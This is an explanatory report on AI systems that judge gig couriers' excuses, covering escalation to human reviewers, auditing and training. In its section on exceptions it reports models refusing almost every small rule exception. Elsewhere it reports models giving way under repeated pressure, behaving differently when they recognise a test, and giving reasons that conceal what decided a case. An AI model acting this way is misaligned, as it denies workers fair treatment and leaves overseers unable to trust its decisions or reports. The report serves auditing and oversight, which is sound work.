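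An operator could therefore separate the two jobs. One copy of the model would talk to the courier, ask about the gaps in her account and write it up as a statement. A second copy, which had never exchanged a message with her, would receive the statement, the rule, the delivery log and any documents, and decide whether to excuse the two deliveries or count them. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that the second copy would be less likely to give in to repeated pressure. It would also see all the facts at once. The depot manager could not pressure it either, if the operator passed on the manager's views only in the file, where the courier could read them.

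But this arrangement resembles the one that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, because the courier would never speak directly to the copy that decides her case. If the first copy's statement leaves out the childminder's call at 18:45, the second copy will conclude that the courier was late before anything happened. So the courier should be able to read and correct the statement before the second copy receives it, and the second copy should have to raise any doubts with her, through the first, before deciding against her.

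## When to pass a case to a human, and what the human adds

No matter how an operator sets up its models, they will decide some couriers' cases wrongly. Human reviewers could correct some of these mistakes, but they cost money and make mistakes too, so the operator has to choose which cases to escalate.

### What a review is worth

Let *a* be the AI's chance of deciding a case wrongly, *h* the chance that the decision is still wrong after human review, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the review. Review lowers the expected loss from *aL* to *hL*, so the AI supervisor should escalate when

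(*a* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the AI is wrong 8% of the time, reviewed decisions are wrong 3% of the time, and a review costs €40. Because review lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, it is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than €800. If a wrongful suspension costs €3,000, review is worth 5% × €3,000 = €150, and the AI should escalate. If a mistaken shift change costs €60, review is worth only €3, and the AI should decide alone.

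The loss has to include what the worker loses. An operator that counted only the €300 it spends on replacing a courier would value reviewing a suspension at €15, so it would never escalate one. The cost of review is easier to calculate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes software that can either answer a question or pass it to an expert. The expert costs something to consult and may be wrong, but may also have information the software lacks. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. In the notation above, the model should escalate when its probability of being right is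 below (1 − *h*) − *c*/*L*. This threshold is 97% − 1.3%, or 95.7%, for the suspension and about 30% for the shift change.

Shaikh warns that a rule to escalate cases when the model is unsure fails mainly when the model is "confidently wrong". A model that is 99% sure a genuine hospital letter is a forgery will not escalate the case, even though the case badly needs a second look.

Models also differ in how readily they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model was told how accurate a simple statistical tool was in similar cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the tool's stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time when it was 91%. Across all models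 and conditions, two-thirds of the models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%.

These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may do better. Either way, an operator can measure error rates for each kind of case and have ordinary software apply the formula, rather than rely on a model's own caution. For excuses, there is no existing set of correct answers to check against, so the operator would have to measure both error rates against the verdicts of a panel with time to investigate.

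### Reviewers who copy, and averages that mislead

If a reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, *h* equals *a*, and the operator pays €40 for a review that corrects no errors. Partial copying can also waste money. A reviewer who copies the AI in 80% of cases, whether or not it is right, and examines the rest properly will be wrong 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 3% = 7% of the time. Her review of a suspension is then worth €30, less than the €40 it costs. If she could examine every case properly with twice the time, at €80 per case, the review would be worth €150 again.

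Reviewers should usually agree with an AI that is right 92% of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they are copying its decisions. The operator can test for copying by adding a few cases with a planted error, such as a wrong time stamp, and counting how many the reviewers notice.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed suspensions are simple and the AI is wrong in 4% of them, while the other 100 involve illness and it is wrong in 44%. Its average error rate is 8%. If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time in both groups, review is worth €30 in a simple case and €1,230 in one that involves illness. The average loss from a shift change hides similar differences. Most couriers would lose about €60, but one who has to miss dialysis could come to serious harm.

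### Cases that always need a person

Some cases should go to a human however confident the AI is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines a confidence threshold with other triggers, so that an agent also escalates before it does anything irreversible, exceeds its budget or leaves its assigned task. An AI supervisor needs triggers suited to the workplace.

| Trigger | Why the AI's confidence is not enough |
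|---|---|
| Dismissal or permanent deactivation | The loss is so large that even a rare mistake justifies a review |
| Illness or disability | The law may require the operator to adjust its rule, and the worker may have held back private details |
| A safety complaint | The worker may have been late because she refused to take a dangerous route, and a penalty would discourage others from speaking up |
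| Disputed facts | Someone may have to phone a witness or look at something outside the records |
| A rule with no precedent | No past cases show how often the AI gets it wrong, and the decision will in effect set policy |
| An accusation against the AI or the operator | The AI would be judging a complaint about itself or the company that controls it |

A lawsuit against Meta illustrates the danger for people who are ill. Employees allege that the company used AI performance ratings and activity monitoring to choose whom to lay off, and that this disproportionately affected people on parental or disability-related leave, according to the Institute for Employment Studies' *AI and inclusion* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations and maintains that people made the decisions. Software that measures activity could easily have this effect, because someone on leave has no activity to record and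 may look like a poor performer.

Couriers will learn that mentioning illness gets a case passed to a person, and some will take advantage of this. The operator can limit the number of reviews by applying the triggers only when the AI would otherwise impose a penalty. If the AI would excuse the courier anyway, nobody needs to examine her illness.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The 3% error rate assumed above depends on reviewers correcting most of the AI's mistakes and adding few of their own. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found little evidence that people can do this. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

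Green argues that an agency can satisfy the first kind of policy with a rubber stamp. Human discretion often makes decisions worse, as the override studies of recruiters and bail judges also found. Policies that require meaningful involvement usually expect reviewers to understand the software, but in several experiments explanations led people to trust its advice even when it was wrong. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which even dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

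Green's second objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad software and to blame the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A private operator could at least test its reviewers before relying on them.

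Much of this evidence concerns predictions, where the reviewer has little information that the software lacks. But someone reviewing a courier's suspension can get new information, for example by ringing the childminder. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) notes that a person also had to complete Luna's record, because earlier talks with the worker had taken place offline. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

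*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by the University of Washington, tested how reviewers respond to biased advice. The 528 participants had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they favoured those candidates about as often.

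The researchers also tested milder bias, at levels they had measured in real models. At these levels, participants' choices followed the AI's so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Even some participants who rated the advice as poor moved towards it.

The main candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a manager who has a hospital document that contradicts the software. It is more relevant to a manager who has two minutes per case and no evidence of her own. She will probably pass the AI's bias on to the worker.

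Newer evidence on explanations is somewhat more encouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that non-experts made fairer parole decisions when the AI's recommendation came with an explanation of its fairness. Such an explanation differs from one of why the AI reached its answer, which may be why the result looks better than those Green reviewed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, recommends testing human reviewers by comparing people who see the AI's prediction with people who decide alone.

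The operator would also have to repeat such tests, because a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time in a quiet month may do much worse when her caseload doubles. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the usual fixed estimate of an expert's reliability with one that changes over time.

### A manager who could not stop a dismissal

Automated systems dismissed Ibrahim Diallo over an unrenewed contract, and several people tried to help him. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) reports that he was eight months into a three-year contract. His manager promised him a new pass, and his recruiter promised to sort out the termination notice. The NZ Herald reports that his director told the support team to restore his access and told him to come to work the next day. The systems still locked him out of almost everything that day.

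Each completed step had automatically triggered another. Disabling Diallo's pass sent an email to security, and other orders closed his accounts one by one. He wrote that nobody could re-enable the pass once the system had disabled it. His case went to increasingly senior people, who took three weeks to find the cause. He got his job back but not his three weeks' pay. His colleagues had become distant, and he soon left.

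The director had judged the case correctly, but her decision had no effect. The Amsterdam court asked Uber to show that its staff had influenced deactivations. An operator should also be able to show that a reviewer's decision takes effect. In the courier's case, one instruction from the reviewer should stop every step that follows from the suspension, reopen the account, restore her ranking and release any pay the platform has withheld. Diallo later said that automated systems should come with "a big giant red button that says 'stop'", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

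### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary is likely to repeat whatever the AI got wrong. The file for the courier's case should contain:

- the rule, the proposed penalty and the date by which someone must decide;
- the log entry for each of the four deliveries;
- her messages in her own words, with any translation beside them, and the hospital document if she sent one;
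- similar past cases, including those in which the platform refused an excuse;
- what the AI could not establish, such as when she left for the hospital, and whom the reviewer could ask.

The file should also include the AI's recommendation, but the reviewer should see it only after she has written down her first view. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with algorithms when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing their suggestions.

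An operator can also save time by asking a person about only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues tested this in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and predicted the paper's overall score from AI ratings of all ten plus human ratings of some. Predictions that used human ratings of three well-chosen aspects were almost as accurate as those that used human ratings of all ten. The most useful human ratings were those that affected the overall score and that the AI's ratings did not already predict.

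In the study, a language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, so real savings may be smaller. For a disputed warning, the AI supervisor could still ask a manager just one question, such as whether the courier's account fits the delivery log. Asking only one question would be a mistake for a dismissal, because no person would have considered the whole case.

The penalty should usually wait until the reviewer has decided. Green points out that review after the fact puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and many of them won't know how to ask for it. Review is also worth less once the penalty has begun. If a suspension costs the courier €3,000 over six weeks and the reviewer gets to it after two, she can prevent at most €2,000 of the loss, so the review is worth €100 instead of €150 unless the platform pays the courier back. Delaying the penalty also gives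 the operator a reason to decide quickly. As under the *Mathews* factors, the balance changes if delay would endanger someone.

### Asking a second AI

A second model can review a case for a few cents, so the formula favours AI review even if it removes only a few mistakes. It will remove fewer if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that the judges' errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that they always erred together. At 0.21, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

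Suppose two models each decide wrongly in 8% of cases, and the operator sends a case to a person whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong in about 2.2%. If the only choice is whether to suspend, two wrong models always agree, so no person would see those cases. Missing 2.2% is still far better than missing 8%, and people would review only about 12% of cases. If the second model is a near copy of the first and the correlation is 0.8, both are wrong in about 6.5% of cases, so the second check helps very little.

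An operator should therefore choose a reviewing model from a different developer, though that may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make more of the same errors, but so do more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

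AI reviewers can also reject too much correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models were always given the evidence of any mistake, and they caught more than 99% of the planted errors. But when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had checked it, some models rejected more of the correct ones. The worst model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two of Anthropic's models barely changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the problem considerably, so a courier's file should state which delivery each document or message concerns.

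A suspicious AI reviewer will let off some couriers who deserved suspension if it checks proposed suspensions, and it will block genuine excuses if it checks proposed excuses. An operator that mainly wants to avoid undue penalties should therefore use it only on suspensions. The cases in the table of triggers still need a person, because a second model cannot phone a witness or be held responsible for closing someone's account.

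### When no human is available, or the order seems unfair

If the reviewers have gone home for the night, the AI supervisor should leave the courier's account open, tell her when a person will decide, and save any evidence that might disappear. It can still excuse her without a reviewer. If a customer has reported an assault, it can suspend her with pay until morning.

If an operator employs no reviewers, the AI supervisor should tell the operator that the case needs a person and propose a response that someone could later reverse, such as a warning instead of deactivation. It should never let the courier believe that a human has looked at her case. Where national law already applies the EU's platform work directive, the supervisor should refuse to suspend her, because only a person may make that decision.

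The AI supervisor may also receive an order that it considers unfair. Suppose a manager tells it to suspend the courier who sent the hospital document, because the platform's rule makes no exception for emergencies. The AI should object before acting, give its reason in a sentence or two, and record the objection where the courier and any later reviewer can read it. If the manager insists and the law allows the penalty, the AI should generally comply, because the operator is responsible for the rule and may have information the AI lacks, and the AI's judgment about fairness may be wrong.

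This is hard on the courier, who still needs money for rent, though the recorded objection may help her win an appeal. But a supervisor that enforced only the rules it agreed with would be rewriting the operator's policy. Schauer objected to unlisted exceptions for the same reason.

The AI supervisor should decline orders that are clearly unlawful or seriously wrong. A manager might tell it to suspend everyone who signed a union petition and to give lateness as the reason, which would be clearly unlawful in many countries. Closing an injured courier's account while she is using the app to call for help would be seriously wrong whether or not it broke a law. If the AI supervisor only suspects that an order is unlawful, it should ask for legal advice and hold the penalty in the meantime. When it declines an order, it should tell the manager that it won't carry it out and explain why. It should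 not lock the manager out or try to stop him from carrying out the order himself, but he is then responsible for doing so.

It should not help her secretly either, for example by deleting the record of a late delivery or reporting a suspension it never imposed. The operator could not tell this help from a malfunction, and nobody could check whether the courier deserved it. A model that falsifies records for a worker it believes might also falsify them for a manager who persuades it. The next courier may also need the same log to prove she was on time.

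## Training and auditing an AI supervisor

An operator can tell its AI supervisor to ask questions before suspending anyone, object openly to unfair orders and never falsify a record. But the operator usually gets the underlying model from a developer, who has already trained it to give some people's instructions and interests more weight than others'. How the supervisor treats a courier depends partly on that training.

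### Where a worker fits in the developers' documents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. A model acts on behalf of its "principals", who are Anthropic, the operators that build products with the model, and the users who talk to it. Other people in a conversation are "non-principal humans". A model negotiating with one of them for someone else should be honest and considerate towards that person but not represent their interests.

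A courier who writes to the AI supervisor in the app is probably a user, because the constitution assigns roles by what a person does in the conversation. Operators may limit what the model does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. By default, the model should tell her what it cannot help with, so she can look elsewhere, and should never deny being an AI if she sincerely asks. But if the model reads her file overnight and recommends a suspension, she is a third party because she is not in the conversation. The model should still consider her wellbeing, but she has none of the user's specific protections.

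This scheme of roles has no category for a person over whom the model has authority. Suspending a courier harms her basic interests, but legitimate businesses sometimes have to suspend people. Under the constitution, the model should follow instructions that make sense for a legitimate business, but give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. One model might take this as permission to enforce a limit of three late deliveries, and another as a reason to ask for more context. The operator should settle the question by stating in its instructions what the supervisor must do for a courier before penalising her.

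Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They favour strict rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Excuses could meet all three conditions. They also suggest that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its answer works as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 couriers facing suspension each say, without proof, that a child is in hospital. If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a wrongful excuse, the model should excuse them all as long as more than 100 are telling the truth. However, the exercise treats the share of liars as fixed, and a lenient policy will increase it.

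OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that when they conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to obey developers and users unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or a safer answer. The version of 29 October 2026 puts more weight on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should be able to handle situations their instructions do not address while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

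Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care, one of the new version's five core values, as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. That would cover a courier who never writes to the model, but it leaves open how much her circumstances count against an operator's rule.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that resembles Aristotle's argument for equity. OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". But it adds that a model that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should raise the problem and let the person decide. This favours asking the operator about a hardship that nobody listed over quietly granting an exception. Mowshowitz also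 notes a new instruction not to get round a prohibition indirectly, which would rule out relabelling a late delivery as cancelled.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts the most weight on obedience. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. Human control protects the courier only if the people in control look at her case. A model could follow this ranking perfectly and still carry out a harsh suspension that a manager had properly ordered.

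### Models that would not make exceptions

In the most direct experiment on exceptions, models were much stricter than people. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a request that broke it. A shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, but the customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. A professor has ruled out extensions, but a student mistook "12pm" for midnight and handed in a paper hours late. Each scenario had six versions. For example, in a scenario where a friend has set a $10 limit for flour, the cheapest bag costs from one cent to $15 over the limit, depending on the version. The researchers gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

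People were flexible about small violations. When the flour cost one cent too much, 92% bought it, and 79% gave food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. Fewer made exceptions for large violations. About 60% would deliver a pizza just outside the permitted radius, but only 9% would deliver one 15 miles outside it.

The models refused almost every request, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

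The researchers then tried three remedies. The first, asking models to reason within an ethical framework, mostly changed how they justified refusing. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o cited the risk that the extra cent might upset the friend, and when told to consider virtue, it called spending the cent a minor breach of integrity. The second, asking models to reason step by step, helped a little. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between its refusal rates and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

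Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' verdicts, either alone or with the participants' explanations, which were about a sentence long.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
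| Trained on verdicts | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations for one scenario, tested on the others | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 verdicts, probably because a verdict can support several lessons. A "yes" to the customer with the torn shirt could mean that small tears don't matter, that customers are usually honest, or that the shop caused the damage. One participant explained, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible." This identifies fault as the relevant fact, and the same principle would excuse a courier delayed by a restaurant.

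Gemini, however, did slightly better with verdicts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a large number of verdicts can make up for the missing reasons, but GPT-4o had as many verdicts and improved less. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected much of the training data, leaving four scenarios with verdicts and five with explanations. An operator should probably collect explanations but would have to test whether they help its own model.

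The last row of the table shows that both models handled new scenarios much better after training on a single one. This is the most encouraging result for operators, since no training set can include every hardship. The models' refusals also rose and fell with the size of the violation, roughly as people's did, so the models had not simply become more lenient.

Copying people's refusal rates is still a doubtful goal for a supervisor. If 60% of people would deliver just outside the radius, a model that matched them exactly would accept 60% of identical requests and refuse the rest, which Kahneman and his colleagues call noise. When the researchers removed the randomness from the fine-tuned models, each generally gave the same answer to the same case, which treats customers alike but cannot reproduce the split in people's answers.

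The scenarios also presented the excuse as a fact. The models were told that the shirt was torn on arrival, whereas a supervisor has only the courier's word that her child was ill. The study therefore measured whether models would make an exception for a deserving person, but it did not test whether they could identify one.

All 13 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later ones seem less rigid, though the evidence is indirect. One of the ten scenarios concerned an airline that does not allow changes to its cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, found a way around a similar rule in a different test. Luna, the shop manager, overlooked eleven late arrivals in 2026, partly because it had lost track of its own handbook. Better reasoning alone may not explain the change, since the models that refused in the study included o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI built to reason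 before answering. An operator can find out how rigid its own model is by running the 60 combinations, each of which takes only a sentence or two to answer.

### Whether the training carries over

Other research gives mixed evidence on whether good behaviour spreads beyond the training cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

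In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A supervisor trained on 5,000 late deliveries might handle lateness sensibly but refuse every excuse when a courier disputes a customer's rating. The operator can check for this by keeping some types of dispute out of the training data and using them only for testing. For example, it could train the model on lateness and damaged goods, then test it on cases where couriers refused an unsafe route. The Anthropic experiments also suggest that training the model to advise a depot manager on hard cases may teach it more about excuses than further examples of its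 own decisions would.

### What the score rewards

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An operator that trains its supervisor this way has to choose what to score, and using the figures it already collects would reinforce the wrong behavior.

Suppose training scores the model on the company's costs. Accepting a false excuse costs €60 in refunds and further late deliveries, while suspending a truthful courier costs only €10, because others are waiting to join. Excusing a courier then costs the company less on average only if her story is more than 60 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 86%, likely to be true. Few undocumented stories are that certain, so the model learns to refuse them. The score leaves out the €3,000 that a wrongful suspension might cost the courier. Including it would lower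 the threshold to about 2%, which is probably too lenient because it would attract more false excuses.

If the operator scores the model on couriers' ratings instead, the model learns to give in, because couriers will give it five stars when it excuses them and one star when it refuses, whether or not the decision was right. If depot managers rated it, the model would learn to agree with them.

Combining the two scores does not solve the problem. Suppose excusing earns 5 points for approval and loses 3 for cost, while refusing earns 1 and loses nothing. Excusing then scores 2 and refusing scores 1, whether or not the courier is honest. If the operator doubles the weight on cost, excusing scores −1, so refusing scores higher for every courier. Training rewards the model for telling good excuses from bad ones only if its score depends on whether the excuse was good.

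An operator rarely learns what really happened in a real case, but it can write training cases in which it knows the truth. The writer first decides what happened, then produces a delivery log, messages and documents to match. In one case, the courier's child falls ill at 18:45. In a matching case, the courier spends the evening working for a rival app. Both couriers send the same message, but they give different answers when the model asks where they were at 19:00. The model loses nine points for suspending the honest courier, one for excusing the dishonest one, and a small fraction of a point for each question it asks. This should teach it to ask questions only when an answer could change its decision. The operator can also set a small penalty for passing a case to a person, so that the model does this only when it is worthwhile.

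The training set should include moving stories that the operator has good reason to reject, such as a traffic jam on the way to a birthday party, and dull, badly written ones that deserve an exception. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. A training set with only clearly honest and clearly fraudulent people would have the same defect. For close cases, the operator should collect explanations from both couriers and depot managers, who know how long restaurants keep people waiting and what a driver can do about it.

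Invented cases can also teach a model shortcuts. If every liar in the training set misspells "hospital", the model will learn to distrust people who spell badly. Twin cases with identical messages prevent this mistake, but the writers may leave other patterns they do not notice.

### Rules and precedents outside the model

Ordinary software can supplement training by giving the model the current rule and the courier's record with every case, so that it does not forget them as Luna did. A rule change then takes effect at the next decision without retraining, and couriers can read the same text as the model. The software should also record which version of the rule applied, so that a reviewer can check the decision months later.

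A log of precedents can help where the rule is vague. A search of the log should match cases by their facts, such as when the courier reported the problem and whether she was already on a delivery. If it matches wording instead, it might match a fluent courier's appeal with other fluent couriers' successful appeals, preserving the advantage that eloquence gave them.

The operator should also show the model the reasons for earlier decisions, not just how many went each way. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scientific papers with four reviews each and had them decide whether a conference should accept each paper. When three vague reviews went against the paper's actual outcome and one detailed review supported it, the models followed the vague majority in 48% of cases. Some of those decisions would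 have been the same from the paper alone, but the reviews raised the rate by 17 percentage points. A supervisor that sees nine refusals with one-line reasons and one carefully argued exception may likewise follow the refusals.

### A paired test

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that rules can make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. An operator that gives its supervisor room for judgement therefore needs more thorough audits than one that uses a counter. The most useful method is to change only one fact in a case and see whether the decision changes.

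Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the supervisor favours couriers who write well. She takes 400 case files and writes each courier's message in two versions, one in fluent English and one in short, misspelt sentences. Both contain the same facts. The supervisor decides all 800 cases separately, with these results:

| | Badly written version excused | Badly written version refused |
|---|---|---|
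| **Well-written version excused** | 290 | 32 |
| **Well-written version refused** | 8 | 70 |

The supervisor excused 322 of the well-written versions (80.5%) and 298 of the badly written ones (74.5%). In 360 pairs, it made the same decision for both versions. In the other 40, it excused only the well-written version 32 times and only the badly written one 8 times. If wording did not matter, each of those 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of 10,000 audits (McNemar's test).

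The gap of six percentage points is more useful to the operator than the odds. If 2,000 couriers a month send excuses that read like the second version, the AI supervisor refuses about 120 of them because of how they write.

A language model may also give different answers to the same file, so the auditor should submit the 400 files twice without changing anything. If 20 pairs disagree, about half of the 40 disagreements in the main test may be due to chance. Chance would not explain why those disagreements favour fluent writers so heavily, but the inconsistency would also be a problem, because about one courier in twenty could get a different answer by asking again.

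A supervisor that excuses everyone would pass this test, and so would a counter that ignores messages. The auditor therefore also needs pairs in which the decision should change. In one version the delivery log fits the courier's account, and in the other it shows her making deliveries across the city when she said she was at the hospital. If the supervisor excuses 85% of couriers whose logs fit their accounts and 80% of those whose logs contradict them, it is barely using the log.

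Other pairs can vary details that should not matter, such as the courier's name, sex, first language or mention of a union. They can also vary the time at which she reported the emergency, which is relevant. The auditor should decide beforehand which changes are relevant and how large a gap is acceptable, because an operator that sees the results first may find a justification for any pattern.

### What newer models get wrong

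Xie and colleagues also tested the eight models in two other roles. In one, each model wrote the ruling in a case before the U.S. Supreme Court. The researchers put a false statement about the case's history into one side's argument but left the official record correct. The models repeated the error as fact in only 2.9% of rulings, which is encouraging for cases in which a delivery log contradicts a courier's account.

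The models did worse at passing on doubts. Playing chairs of parliamentary committees, they summarised evidence from witnesses who had each attached two limitations to a claim, such as a small sample or a short time period. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the claims they cited appeared without either limitation. This is a serious risk when one copy of a model interviews the courier and another decides. The courier might write, "I think I left around seven, but I was panicking." If the second copy reads only that she left at seven, and the log shows 18:50, she will appear to have lied.

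Telling the models their duties helped, but it also had a drawback. An instruction to decide independently lowered the rate at which they followed a vague majority from 48% to 28%, and the rate at which they followed a majority that had given detailed reasons from 99% to 91%. Similarly, a supervisor told to be sceptical of fluent stories may start rejecting true ones. After fixing a fault, the operator should rerun the whole audit, including the cases the supervisor previously got right.

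### False excuses, replays and test appeals

To test for gullibility, the auditor can write false excuses of varying quality. Some should contradict the log, some should include forged documents, and some should come from a writer who has read the list of accepted reasons and tailors the excuse to fit. The test should include pressure over several messages, since models often give way when a person keeps arguing. The auditor should count separately the lies that the supervisor could not have exposed by checking records or asking questions, because accepting one of those may be the correct judgment under the operator's standard of proof.

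Past decisions provide more realistic material. Andon Labs replayed a single dismissal with several models, and an operator can do the same with thousands of old files before changing its model. If the new model disagrees with the old one in 100 of 2,000 cases, a panel can study those 100, along with a random sample of the rest, because the two models may share mistakes. But if the earlier supervisor never asked why the courier was late, the file contains no answer, and the replay cannot show whether the new model would have asked.

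Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even in what looks like an evaluation, so OpenAI seems to have this problem in mind. An auditor can reduce the risk by mixing test cases in the same format with the day's real ones, provided no real courier is penalised as a result.

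The appeals process needs its own test, because the overturn rate is a poor measure of how many wrongful penalties go uncorrected. The auditor can create test accounts, suspend half for good reason and half without one, and appeal through the same app that couriers use. She can record how long a reply takes, whether the reviewer opens the evidence, and how many appeals of each kind succeed. If the reviewers restore 18 of 30 wrongly suspended accounts, they miss 40% of the mistakes that reach them. She should also check that each successful appeal reopens the account and restores its ranking. Some test appeals should come from a person who writes poorly or gives up after the first refusal, since a process that works only for persistent people will leave many couriers without a remedy.

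### Checking the stated reasons

A supervisor that refuses an excuse may write, "No message was sent until the following day." An auditor can check this claim against the log, and software can do much of this checking for a large sample. Xie and colleagues used a language model to classify rulings and reports and required it to supply a word-for-word quotation, which software then looked for in the text. An operator could similarly require its supervisor to link every factual claim to a log entry or message, and reject any decision whose links do not match.

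The reason a supervisor gives may be true and still not be why it made the decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect what really drives its behaviour, but an auditor should test whether it does. She can rerun the case with the courier's message sent the same night. If the supervisor still refuses, and now objects that the courier sent no document, the late message was probably not decisive. One such case proves little, because a decision can have several sufficient reasons. But if this happens in most cases, the stated reasons are a poor guide for a courier deciding what to dispute.

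The auditor can run the same check on facts that the supervisor did not mention. Suppose the supervisor rejects a courier's excuse because, it says, the log is unclear, but accepts the same excuse when the auditor replaces the courier's foreign name with a local one. The log was unclear, but the supervisor's explanation concealed that the name decided the case.

### New York City's bias audits

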